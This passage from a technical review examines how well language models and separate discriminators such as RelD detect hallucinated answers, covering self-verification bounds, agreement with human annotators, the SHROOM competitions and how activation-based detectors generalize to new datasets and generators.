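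The Anthropic researchers noted that self-rating improved with model size even though the answers to be rated also became more sophisticated. They took this as a sign that verifying is easier than generating. The argument for expecting a generator to catch its own errors needs four premises:

1. To answer well, a model must in effect judge every candidate answer, while a rater only has to judge one.
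2. Checking an answer takes less work or knowledge than finding it.
3. This advantage extends to the wrong answers that the generator itself writes.
4. While rating, the model uses information that it did not use while answering.

Kalai and colleagues make the premise about candidate answers precise with the bound introduced earlier,

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

As before, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors, and err is the generator's error rate. The generator is a base model, which has had only the first stage of training. It classifies a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, and A is the set of all such statements. The "Is-It-Valid" error rate, err_iiv, is how often it misclassifies statements from the half-and-half mixture, in which valid statements are drawn from the training distribution and errors are drawn uniformly.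 The difference between the total probability of A under the model, p̂(A), and under the training distribution, p(A), is δ.

The proof is short. The classifier wrongly rejects a share 1 − p(A) of the valid statements and wrongly accepts a share a of the errors, so

2·err_iiv = 1 − p(A) + a.

Both mistakes have a counterpart in generation. Each wrongly accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so together these errors add at least a to err. The rejected statements have a total probability of 1 − p̂(A) under the model. The valid ones among them account for at most |V|/|E| of that, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest belongs to errors. Therefore

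err ≥ a + 1 − p̂(A) − |V|/|E|,

and replacing p̂(A) with p(A) changes the right-hand side by at most δ, which gives the bound.

For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects every date. It classifies all the errors correctly but misclassifies the valid date, so err_iiv is 0.5. The set A is empty, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

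Suppose the model gives the right date a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other dates. The classifier makes no mistakes, but 10% of the model's sampled answers are still wrong. Judging is easier than answering in the sense that poor judging implies poor answering (as long as |V|/|E| and δ are small), but good judging doesn't guarantee good answering.

Because err_iiv measures only the base model's own probabilities, the bound does not limit a separate discriminator. The bound's test also uses random errors, while a discriminator has to classify errors that a generator wrote, which are usually more plausible.

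Whether checking takes less knowledge than answering depends on the question. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025; not the Lu of the probe study) had language models check answers on nine benchmarks. Checking brought the largest gains on logic puzzles, Sudoku and school math, and smaller gains on tests of factual knowledge. Checking a finished Sudoku is much faster than filling one in, but a model that hasn't learned the date of the first Olympic freestyle skiing event can't check the answer "1988" either. Questions with a source passage, like most of RelQA's, probably fall in between, since the rater can use the proposed answer to decide what to look for in the passage.

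The premise about the generator's own errors is the weakest of the four. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions and then judge its answers. It answered 75.5% correctly, and endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. At these rates, out of 1,000 answers, it would reject about 78 of the 245 wrong ones and 15 of the 755 right ones. A rejection is therefore strong evidence of an error, since 84% of rejected answers are wrong, but about 18% of endorsed answers are wrong too.

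Gemma was better at judging wrong answers it had not written than its own. The researchers measured this with d′, a statistic that is 0 when a rater can't separate right answers from wrong ones. It was 1.67 for Gemma's own answers, 2.57 for plausible wrong answers supplied by the researchers, and 5.08 for unrelated ones. The sharp rise from plausible to unrelated answers suggests that much of the difference comes from how plausible the wrong answer is, rather than who wrote it.

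There is better evidence that rating uses information that answering didn't. When Gemma rates an answer, it can process the question and the complete answer together, which Kumaran and colleagues compare to recognizing a fact instead of recalling it. Among its wrong answers, token probabilities didn't predict which ones it would reject (an AUC of 0.481), but the confidence it had stated earlier did (0.737). When the researchers asked for a second answer after the check, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma always wrote its most probable answer, so random variation between samples can't explain the gain. They found similar patterns with Qwen 2.5 7B and on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, not to answer questions.

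### Do a generator's activations give it an advantage?

A separate discriminator usually can't read the generator's activations, which might contain information about errors that the text doesn't. The Anthropic researchers tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had learned from different data. They compared the models' average P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly:

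| Which model was right | Estimate by A | Estimate by B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only A | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's estimate is slightly higher for the questions that it got right, so P(IK) reflects more than a question's general difficulty. In a related test, the researchers trained each model to predict the other's successes. B predicted A's successes as well as A did (both had an AUC of 0.863), while A predicted B's slightly less well than B did (0.846 compared with 0.872).

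In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) extended this test to five datasets and newer models. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Over the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a question that was hard for one was usually hard for the other. On the remaining factual questions, where exactly one model was right, the model's own activations did better in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. On math questions, they gave no advantage even when exactly one model was right.

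These probes, like P(IK), use only the question, but the activations contain more information once an answer is complete. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's activations just after its answer. It predicted whether Gemma would endorse the answer, with an AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of token probabilities, stated confidence and actual correctness. However, Gemma endorsed about 68% of its wrong answers, so predicting its endorsements more accurately doesn't catch more of those errors.

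### Shared blind spots

A generator that has learned a wrong date is likely to use it both when it answers and when it checks, but a second model may have learned the right one. Lu and colleagues measured the benefit of a check by its verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 answers were right, as were 50 of the 62 that the discriminator accepted, so its verifier gain is 81% − 60%, or 21 percentage points.

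Across 37 models, gains were smallest when a model checked itself and largest when it checked a model from another family, such as a Qwen model checking Llama. The more similar two models' answers were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. The researchers suggest this is because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

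Part of the advantage of checking other families may come from having more wrong answers to correct. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly can gain at most 10 points by checking itself, but up to 60 by checking a model that answers 40% correctly. For the strongest models, checking other families mostly means checking weaker models. The link with similarity is harder to explain this way, because more similar models also accepted a larger share of each other's wrong answers.

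The most direct test of a second model against a second look by the same one doesn't involve question answering. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), reviewers searched for 150 planted errors in 30 Korean-language items: program code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the items and, according to Song's logs, planted the errors. Song compared pairs of reviews, all without the conversation in which Claude had written the items:

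| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---:|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once, GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors, significantly more than two reviews by Claude but not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which found 76. The gain over Claude may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from a third developer, did no better than Claude's own review, so using a different second model is evidently not enough if that model is weaker.

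A second model also introduces errors of its own. About 9% of the false alarms from the other models came from gaps or differences in their knowledge, mostly when they flagged a feature or tool mentioned in the text as nonexistent. Different models' errors overlap as well. Song cites an analysis of over 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

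The case for RelD, unlike the case for a second chatbot, rests on its training on graded answers, including many wrong ones that the generators might have endorsed. If the grades are right, this training can teach it to reject errors that a general-purpose model would accept. But wrong grades teach it new mistakes, such as accepting a wrong answer because it shares most of its words with the reference.

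### Cost and evidence

Self-rating takes little work to set up. P(True) takes one extra pass over the question and answer, and the version with five brainstormed answers requires generating four more. RelD uses less compute per answer, because the largest version of ELECTRA has about 335 million parameters, while the smallest of RelD's five generators has 6 billion. But building its training data required more than four million generated answers, so training RelD is only worthwhile if it will rate a great many answers. Using a second large model avoids the training but requires running another full-sized model for every check. Song matched the number of reviews but not the compute they used, so the study doesn't show which pair finds the most errors for a given amount of compute.

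Both kinds of rater do better with a source to check against. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The figure rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. A good source can matter more than which model does the rating, because it supplies facts that both models may lack. RelD, though a separate model, is at a disadvantage here because its short input holds much less of a source than a generator can read when rating its own answer.

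## Agreement with human judges

RelD's training labels come from a formula, so high accuracy against them could mean only that RelD has learned to reproduce the formula. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared RelD's scores with volunteers' ratings of the answers.

### How the volunteers rated the answers

Chen and colleagues drew 9,000 question-answer pairs at random from RelQA, 1,000 from each of its nine datasets. Nine volunteers split into three groups, with 3,000 pairs per group, rated each answer 0 or 1. The researchers don't say whether the volunteers saw the reference answer or the source passage. A volunteer who has the reference answer will mostly check for a match, much as the formula does, while one who sees only the question and the answer has to rely on what they know.

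To measure how well the volunteers agreed, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the share of pairs of ratings of the same answer that differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ if one shuffled all the ratings among the answers. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose three volunteers rate four answers:

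| Answer | Volunteer 1 | Volunteer 2 | Volunteer 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each answer has three pairs of ratings, 12 in all. Only two pairs differ, both for answer D, so Dₒ is 2/12, or 0.167. The table contains eight ones and four zeros, so two ratings drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 8 × 4 / (12 × 11), or 0.485. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.167/0.485, or 0.66. Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

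The correction for chance can make a big difference. If the volunteers had also given answer C three ones, they would still agree on 10 of the 12 pairs. But 11 of the 12 ratings would be ones, Dₑ would fall to 0.167, and alpha would be 0. When raters approve of nearly everything, their agreement is little evidence that they can tell good answers from bad ones.

Chen and colleagues replaced any question-answer pair with agreement below 0.7. Alpha describes a set of answers, and they don't explain how they applied it to a single one. If three volunteers rated each answer, the ratings were either unanimous or split two to one. For a split answer, alpha computed on that answer alone is 0, the share of pairs of volunteers who agree is 0.33, and the majority's share of the votes is 0.67. All three are below 0.7, so the rule probably removed every split answer. The paper doesn't report the number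 of discarded answers or the value of alpha before the replacements.

### Results for the five generators

| Generator | Accuracy against the final tag | AUC against human ratings |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaMA | 0.855 | 0.826 |
| BLOOM | 0.846 | 0.830 |
| GPT-J | 0.827 | 0.835 |
| GPT-3 | 0.863 | 0.869 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.881 | 0.894 |

Guessing each dataset's more common tag would be right about 64% of the time. RelD's average accuracy is 85.4%, so it makes about 60% fewer errors than this guessing would. The comparison is approximate because it weights the datasets equally, while RelD was tested on all of RelQA, where some datasets are probably much larger than others.

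For the AUC, chance level (0.5) is too low a baseline. Ranking answers only by their dataset, with everything from SQuAD at the top and everything from QuAC at the bottom, would give an AUC of about 0.70 against the final tag, with the datasets weighted equally. Chen and colleagues don't publish the human ratings by dataset, so one can't calculate the same baseline for them, but recognizing the dataset would probably help predict them too. RelD's average AUC of 0.85 is well above 0.70, so RelD must be using more than the dataset.

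The researchers also sorted RelD's verdicts by whether the answer and the verdict were right, and found that RelD very rarely rejected a right answer. RelD misjudges about 15% of answers in RelQA. If the pattern holds for the whole dataset, nearly all of these errors are wrong answers that RelD accepted. About 46% of RelQA's answers are tagged "unreliable", so RelD would miss roughly a third of them. That would be a serious weakness in a model meant to catch unreliable answers, and the accuracy figure does not show it. The estimate is rough because it is based on a plot of clustered examples, not a count.

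### Can the formula replace human ratings?

Chen and colleagues conclude that RelQA's automatic scoring "could largely replace human scoring". They base this on a strong correlation between automatic and human evaluations (p < 0.01), but the results don't support so broad a conclusion.

The two columns use different measures, accuracy for the tags and AUC for the human judgments. Both average about 0.85, but with normally distributed scores, as in the earlier comparison of accuracy and AUC, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to an accuracy of only about 77%. RelD may therefore match the tags considerably better than it matches people. The paper also averages the accuracy and the AUC into one score for each generator, which has no clear meaning.

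The correlation is also weak evidence. It is 0.80 across the five pairs of figures in the table, with a p-value of about 0.10. Chen and colleagues may have obtained their smaller p-value from more data points, such as the separate rounds of cross-validation, but they don't say so. The correlation depends on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which score highest in both columns. Among the other three generators, the order by accuracy is the reverse of the order by AUC, with LLaMA highest in accuracy and lowest in AUC.

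Even a perfect correlation would show only that RelD does better on the same generators by both measures. To replace human ratings, the tags would have to match them answer by answer. If RelD agreed with the tags on 85% of answers and with people on 77%, the tags could match people's ratings on anywhere from 62% to 92% of answers, because a tag and a human rating differ exactly when RelD agrees with only one of them. Chen and colleagues had both a tag and a human rating for each of the 9,000 answers, so they could have reported how often the two matched.

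Two other choices probably made the agreement with people look better than it is. The researchers removed the disputed answers, which are likely to be the hardest to classify. They also tuned RelD for agreement with human ratings, apparently the same ones they used for the final test. A stricter test would use some of the rated answers for tuning and the rest for testing, with disputed answers in both sets.

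The results show that RelD's scores help predict people's judgments, at least for clear-cut answers. This is useful, but it does not support the conclusion that people are no longer needed.

### A separate human-labeled test set

*HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) kept its human labels separate from its training data. Its detector asks a generator the same question several times. A language model trained to recognize entailment and contradiction compares the responses with each other and with the question, and a classifier uses these comparisons to predict hallucinations. An LLM judge labeled the training data, after a trial in which its labels matched those of human experts on 89.4% of 500 responses.

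Three experts labeled the test set of 19,560 responses, ten for each of 1,956 questions. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83 (nearly the same as Krippendorff's alpha on data of this kind). The experts had the reference answers, and many of the questions were trivia or math problems, which probably made agreement easier. On the human-labeled questions about math, science and general knowledge, the best version of the detector had an AUC of 0.76. This figure is the most comparable to RelD's 0.85, although the questions and generators differed.

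The paper's human evaluation reports higher numbers, but they measure how often experts agreed with HalluCounter's choice of the best sampled response, not how well it classifies answers. The experts reviewed its choices for 500 questions from each of two collections. They agreed in 82.4% of cases for questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and in 84% for the other collection. When all the responses came from Llama-3-70B, the figures were 75.8% and 86%.

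These percentages measure how often experts agreed with HalluCounter's choice of response, not how accurately it detects hallucinations. If HalluCounter classifies the generator as hallucinating, it picks the least contradictory of the responses that it classified as hallucinated. An expert can agree that this is the best choice available even though the answer is false. The experts also judged each choice in light of HalluCounter's classification of the generator, which may have influenced them.

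### Keeping the disagreement

SHROOM, a series of competitions in hallucination detection, treats disagreement between judges as data instead of removing the disputed answers. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes the first competition, which used 4,000 outputs from systems that translate sentences, paraphrase them, or define a word from an example of its use. A typical hallucination is a paraphrase that turns "I am not sure where my phone is" into a question about locating Android phones.

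Five paid annotators labeled each output. They answered yes or no to the question of whether it contained only information supported by a reference text, so the criterion was support, not truth about the world. Each output therefore has two labels. One is the majority verdict, and the other is the share of annotators who called the output a hallucination:

| Votes for "hallucination" | Vote share | Majority label |
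|---:|---:|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.0 | Not a hallucination |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | Not a hallucination |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4 | Not a hallucination |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | Hallucination |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | Hallucination |
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | Hallucination |

The organizers ranked detectors by their accuracy on the majority label and broke ties by the Spearman correlation (ρ) between the detector's scores and the vote share. This correlation is 1 if the two put the outputs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The organizers call it "calibration", but like AUC, it depends only on the order of the scores.

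ρ can distinguish between detectors that have the same accuracy. For example, suppose five outputs have vote shares of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. One detector scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, both have perfect accuracy. But ρ is 1 for the first detector and 0.5 for the second, which gives its highest score to an output that two of the five annotators accepted.

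The competition had two tracks. In one, teams could use the model that had produced each output, and in the other they couldn't:

| | Accuracy, without the model | ρ, without the model | Accuracy, with the model | ρ, with the model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top-ranked team | 0.847 | 0.770 | 0.813 | 0.699 |
| Organizers' baseline | 0.697 | 0.403 | 0.745 | 0.488 |
| Most frequent label | 0.593 | – | 0.633 | – |

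The baseline was Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose language model, prompted to judge whether the reference supported the output. The top accuracies are similar to RelD's, but the tasks are quite different. SHROOM's detectors could use the reference text, which RelD never receives. RelD learned from over a million labeled answers, compared with about a thousand for SHROOM's teams.

The annotators split three to two on 29% to 32% of the outputs. Some splits reflected real ambiguity, such as whether "cigarette" covers anything one can smoke or only tobacco. Others may have occurred by chance because there were only five votes. Even if 80% of all people would accept an output, five randomly chosen people will split three to two about a quarter of the time.

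These figures indicate how much RelD's filtering could matter. Picking three of the five votes on each SHROOM output at random, and discarding the output unless all three agreed, would remove 90% of the outputs that split three to two and 60% of those with a single dissenter. RelQA's answers may well be less contentious than SHROOM's outputs, but the same filter would make any dataset look more clear-cut than it is.

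Detectors can probably predict the majority judgment to some extent on outputs that split the judges, though much less well than on clear ones. Mickus and colleagues point out that the best scores are consistent with detectors that classify the clear outputs well and guess on the split ones, but this is barely possible for the top team in the track without model access. Guessing on the 30% of outputs that are split would contribute 15 percentage points, so the team's overall accuracy of 84.7% would require about 99.6% accuracy on the rest. Accuracies of 93% on the clear outputs and 65% on the split ones are more plausible and give almost the same total.

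### Training on the share of votes

A detector can also be trained to predict the vote share, which makes detection a regression problem as well as a yes-or-no one. As with P(IK), cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the share, so the detector should learn to predict 0.6 for an output with three votes out of five. Training on the majority label instead pushes the prediction toward 1, even though two annotators disagreed. Squared error is also lowest at 0.6 when the target is the vote share and at 1 when it is the majority label.

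A vote share is easier to interpret than RelD's final score, because a 0.6 means three of five people found the output unsupported. The share doesn't measure how serious the error is, since a small mistake that everyone notices gets a 1.

In *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Grigoriadou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024) trained an existing hallucination detector twice on SHROOM's 1,000 validation outputs, once on the majority labels and once on the share of annotators who accepted each output. The first version supplied the verdicts and the second the scores. Without model access, this reached an accuracy of 0.778 and a ρ of 0.668. Combining it with two other detectors raised accuracy slightly, to 0.780, but lowered ρ to 0.643, so a change that improves one measure can worsen the other. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of applying a simple threshold to the second version's scores,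 so it's unclear whether training two versions was necessary.

The combined detector's errors were most common among outputs with a vote share of 0.6. The judges labelled these outputs hallucinations by the narrowest possible majority, so where the detector erred, one changed vote would have made its verdict correct.

### Later competitions and newer models

In the next edition, detectors had to identify which part of an answer was hallucinated. Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, collected answers in 14 languages from 38 language models and had at least three annotators mark every passage that Wikipedia didn't support. The organizers used ρ to compare a detector's score for each character with the share of annotators who marked it. They also measured the overlap between the passages the detector marked and those a majority of annotators marked, dividing the number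 of characters in both sets by the number in either. If the majority marks all of "1988" and the detector marks only "88", the overlap is 0.5.

Some teams built detectors that imitate the annotators. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) used one language model to flag possibly hallucinated passages and three others to vote on them, and came first in Arabic and Basque. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025), another high-ranking entry, averaged an overlap of 0.531 and a ρ of 0.567.

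Agreement between the annotators ranged from 0.485 in English to 0.873 in Italian. This measure is the average share of annotators who marked a character, counting only characters that at least one annotator marked. With three annotators, it therefore can't fall below 0.33. The minimum is lower with more annotators, and more people marked each English answer, but the organizers found that this explains only part of the difference.

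*SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate 2025 edition that returned to yes-or-no verdicts, this time on texts about scientific publications in nine languages.

The 2026 edition moved to models that answer questions about images. Its data came from *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), in which three annotators marked errors in answers from five recent open models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, and in answers that people had written with deliberate mistakes. The annotators agreed most about the deliberate mistakes and least about randomly chosen model answers, which are the kind of output a discriminator has to judge in practice.

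The annotators largely disagreed about the exact passages. According to *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), which describes one of the competing systems, 80% to 86% of the characters that anyone marked were marked by only one of the three annotators. By the 2025 measure, that would be an agreement of about 0.38 to 0.47, close to the minimum of 0.33. Long errors strongly affect these figures, since a tenth of the responses contain more than half of the marked characters. Some disputes were about true statements. For example, annotators marked a correct guess at where a photograph was taken because the image didn't prove it.

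*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems averaged a ρ of 0.58 and an overlap of 0.51. The overlap is similar to the 2025 results but was measured under a different rule. In 2025, a character counted as hallucinated if a majority of annotators had marked it, while in 2026 one annotator was enough. Under the new rule, a detector that marked exactly the characters with at least two votes would cover only 14% to 20% of the characters counted as hallucinated.

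The ranking of the systems was also uncertain. When the organizers repeatedly resampled the English test data and ranked the systems by a version of ρ that also accounts for the type of error, the 95% interval for the leading team's rank ran from first to tenth. Small differences between detectors, such as RelD scoring half a point higher with ELECTRA than with DeBERTa, need this kind of check before they can be treated as real.

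## Performance on datasets and models not seen in training

The results for RelD so far come from the same nine datasets and five generators that supplied its training data. Users of such a discriminator would probably have different questions and a newer generator. The kind of error can also be new, as when a discriminator trained on wrong dates has to judge an invented citation. A discriminator can handle a change in dataset, generator or kind of error and still fail on another of these changes, so it matters which ones a test includes.

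### RelD on unseen datasets

Chen and colleagues tested RelD on new datasets. They divided the nine datasets at random into familiar and unseen ones, in ratios from 1:8 to 8:1, and drew 3,000 examples from each. RelD trained on 70% of the familiar examples. The researchers then tested it on the other 30% and on all the examples from the unseen datasets, and ran each ratio five times. The table averages their results over the five generators:

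| Familiar datasets | Accuracy against final tag, familiar | Accuracy against final tag, unseen | AUC against human ratings, familiar | AUC against human ratings, unseen |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.698 | 0.677 | 0.552 | 0.463 |
| 2 | 0.721 | 0.679 | 0.671 | 0.550 |
| 4 | 0.780 | 0.746 | 0.755 | 0.642 |
| 5 | 0.780 | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.727 |
| 6 | 0.805 | 0.795 | 0.790 | 0.753 |
| 8 | 0.830 | 0.818 | 0.869 | 0.743 |

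Discriminators trained on one dataset had an AUC against human ratings of 0.445 to 0.487 on unseen datasets, depending on the generator, which is slightly worse than guessing. Those trained on eight datasets had an AUC of 0.721 to 0.795 on unseen datasets, compared with 0.850 to 0.897 on datasets seen in training.

On unseen datasets, RelD's average AUC was 0.743, which means that it ranks a wrong answer above a right one in about 26% of pairs, twice as often as on familiar datasets. Chen and colleagues still conclude that RelD generalizes strongly, because every score was above 0.7 once it had trained on at least five datasets. The training data always contained answers by all five generators, so the experiment didn't test RelD on a new generator. Some of the unseen datasets were also similar to the training data. TriviaQA counts as two datasets, which differ mainly in where the supporting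 documents come from, and when only one of them was unseen, RelD had trained on the other.

The two measures also give different results. When the number of training datasets increased from five to eight, accuracy against the tags of unseen datasets rose from 0.736 to 0.818, but the AUC against human ratings hardly changed. With one training dataset, RelD matched 68% of the unseen tags, compared with roughly 51% from calling every answer reliable, yet its ranking of answers matched human ratings no better than chance. Some of what RelD learns and carries over to new datasets is evidently the scoring formula rather than what people count as a right answer.

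Part of the drop from 0.869 on familiar datasets to 0.743 on an unseen one may also have little to do with the dataset being new. With eight training datasets, the familiar test mixes eight sources with very different shares of reliable answers, while the unseen test contains only one source. A discriminator can therefore raise its score on the familiar test just by recognizing which dataset an answer comes from, which doesn't help on the unseen test. With one training dataset, the familiar test has no such mixture, and RelD's AUC was only 0.55 even on that test. However, RelD then had only about 2,100 training examples, against 16,800 with eight datasets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

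### Learning the dataset instead of the error

Suppose a discriminator trains on equal numbers of answers from SQuAD, where 79% have a "reliable" final tag, and QuAC, where only 16% do, and it learns only to tell the two datasets apart. This is easy because QuAC's questions come with a conversation. The discriminator would pass every SQuAD answer and reject every QuAC answer. On new answers from the same two datasets, its accuracy would be 81% and its AUC 0.81, not far below RelD's results on the whole of RelQA, but its AUC within either dataset would be 0.5. It would also reject every answer from CoQA, where the questions also continue a conversation, although 46% of those answers have a "reliable" tag.

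*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines published detectors' results on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked every passage that the source text didn't support. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarizing news, and describing a business from structured data. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

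A rule that labels every business description hallucinated and every other answer reliable got an AUC of 0.712 without using the answer's text. ReDeEP, a leading detector based on the generator's internal activations, got 0.733. Within individual tasks, ReDeEP scored 0.395, 0.577 and 0.636, so most of its overall score came from differences between tasks. Such differences are easy to detect from activations, and a simple classifier identified the business descriptions perfectly, probably because their prompts contain JSON data.

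Test sets can contain other shortcuts. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, note that some common evaluations put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On HaluEval, a score based only on the wording of the two answers reached an AUC of 0.98. A detector with a similar score on HaluEval may have learned how its hallucinated answers are phrased, which would not help on another dataset. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of detection benchmarks, rightly treats a score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together.

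### Activation-based detectors on new datasets

Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD. Both datasets give the generator a source text, and RAGTruth's question-answering task closely resembles SQuAD's, but the AUCs for Llama-2-7B still fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. The results were no better when the detectors were trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth.

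Some of these figures may exaggerate the failure. One classifier trained on SQuAD flagged every RAGTruth answer and has a reported AUC of exactly 0.5 on all three tasks. Computing the AUC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores would give that result, and several of the other figures follow the same pattern. If they were computed this way, a badly placed threshold could hide a usable ranking. SAPLMA, a small network trained on activations, doesn't show this pattern, but its AUC still fell from 0.75 on RAGTruth to 0.55 on SQuAD. The grading changed along with the questions, since people graded the RAGTruth answers and a language model graded the SQuAD answers against references.

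Other studies have found similar drops. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a detector for the medical model BioMistral-7B scored 0.954 on the artificially generated part of PubMedQA, which it had trained on, and 0.737 on the expert-labeled part. On two sets of medical exam questions, it scored 0.499 and 0.474. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors on two question-answering datasets and tested them on a third, but the detectors did not transfer robustly. The paper suggests that the datasets differed too much in answer format and type of error.

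A detector that scores well on the dataset it was trained on may still do poorly on others. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), the probe trained on biomedical questions had the highest AUC on its own dataset, 0.969, but only 0.626 and 0.646 on the other two. The probe trained on NQ-Open had the lowest AUC on its own dataset, 0.702, but reached 0.809 on the biomedical questions. Right and wrong answers to the biomedical questions seem easy to separate, which would help any detector tested on them.

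Some detectors still work on new data. *TriLens* (2026) measures how uncertain a generator's predictions are at each of its layers. Its average AUC was 0.848 over 12 pairs of different training and test datasets, compared with 0.907 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. SAPLMA averaged 0.678 on the same 12 pairs. Measures of uncertainty may transfer across datasets better than raw activations, which also encode the topic and prompt format.

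*CHAIR* (Sun, 2025) also used a few summary numbers per answer, taken from the probability that each layer gives the answer. Its classifier ranks the candidate answers to a multiple-choice question. Training it on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 0.09, almost as much as training it on TruthfulQA itself (0.11). Training it on TruthfulQA raised accuracy on MMLU by only 0.02, compared with 0.11 after training on MMLU. The classifier can't use the main shortcut, recognizing the dataset, to rank the candidates because they all answer the same question.

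Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, used no dataset labels. They asked a language model to check each statement, then trained a classifier on the model's activations to predict the model's stated confidence. Accuracy on new topics and datasets was 3.1% lower on average, with changes ranging from a gain of 6 percentage points to a loss of more than 10. On most of the harder datasets, accuracy was below 70% to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

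### New generators

A detector that reads the generator's activations is especially hard to apply to a new generator, because different networks store information differently. In *CHORD*, classifiers trained on one model's activations and tested on another's had AUCs of 0.47 to 0.52. Features that describe how different tokens' activations relate to each other raised the AUCs to between 0.62 and 0.67, still below the 0.75 of semantic entropy, which needs no training.

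The problem largely disappears if the same model reads the answers from every generator. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, labeled the training data. The researchers had each of five models read text by the other four. The probes' AUC on this text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUC on the model's own text. Probes in larger models did better on every generator's text, and text by larger generators was harder to judge.

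These entity probes also worked on new questions. On HealthBench, a set of medical prompts not used in training, the best probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.906, nearly the same as on familiar prompts (0.905). It reached 0.875 on math problems, where the errors usually aren't invented entities. However, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts.

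The labels used to compute these figures are imperfect. In a sample of 50 entities, Claude's labels matched a person's 84% of the time. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labeling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The same procedure labeled the training data and the long-text test data, so a probe could also have learned some of the procedure's biases. A probe that detects invented entities can miss a false claim that connects two real ones, such as one that names the right person but the wrong prize.

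In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) applied the same idea to answers that should be based on a source text. A language model reads the source, the question and the finished answer, and a simple classifier on its activations estimates whether the source supports the answer. They trained the classifier on 15,090 RAGTruth answers. On its own, it had an AUC of 0.811 to 0.916, depending on which of six generators wrote the answers. Combined with a second detector that marks unsupported passages, it had an AUC of 0.858 to 0.934.

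All six generators had also supplied training answers, so the researchers retrained the probe with one generator left out, in three ways:

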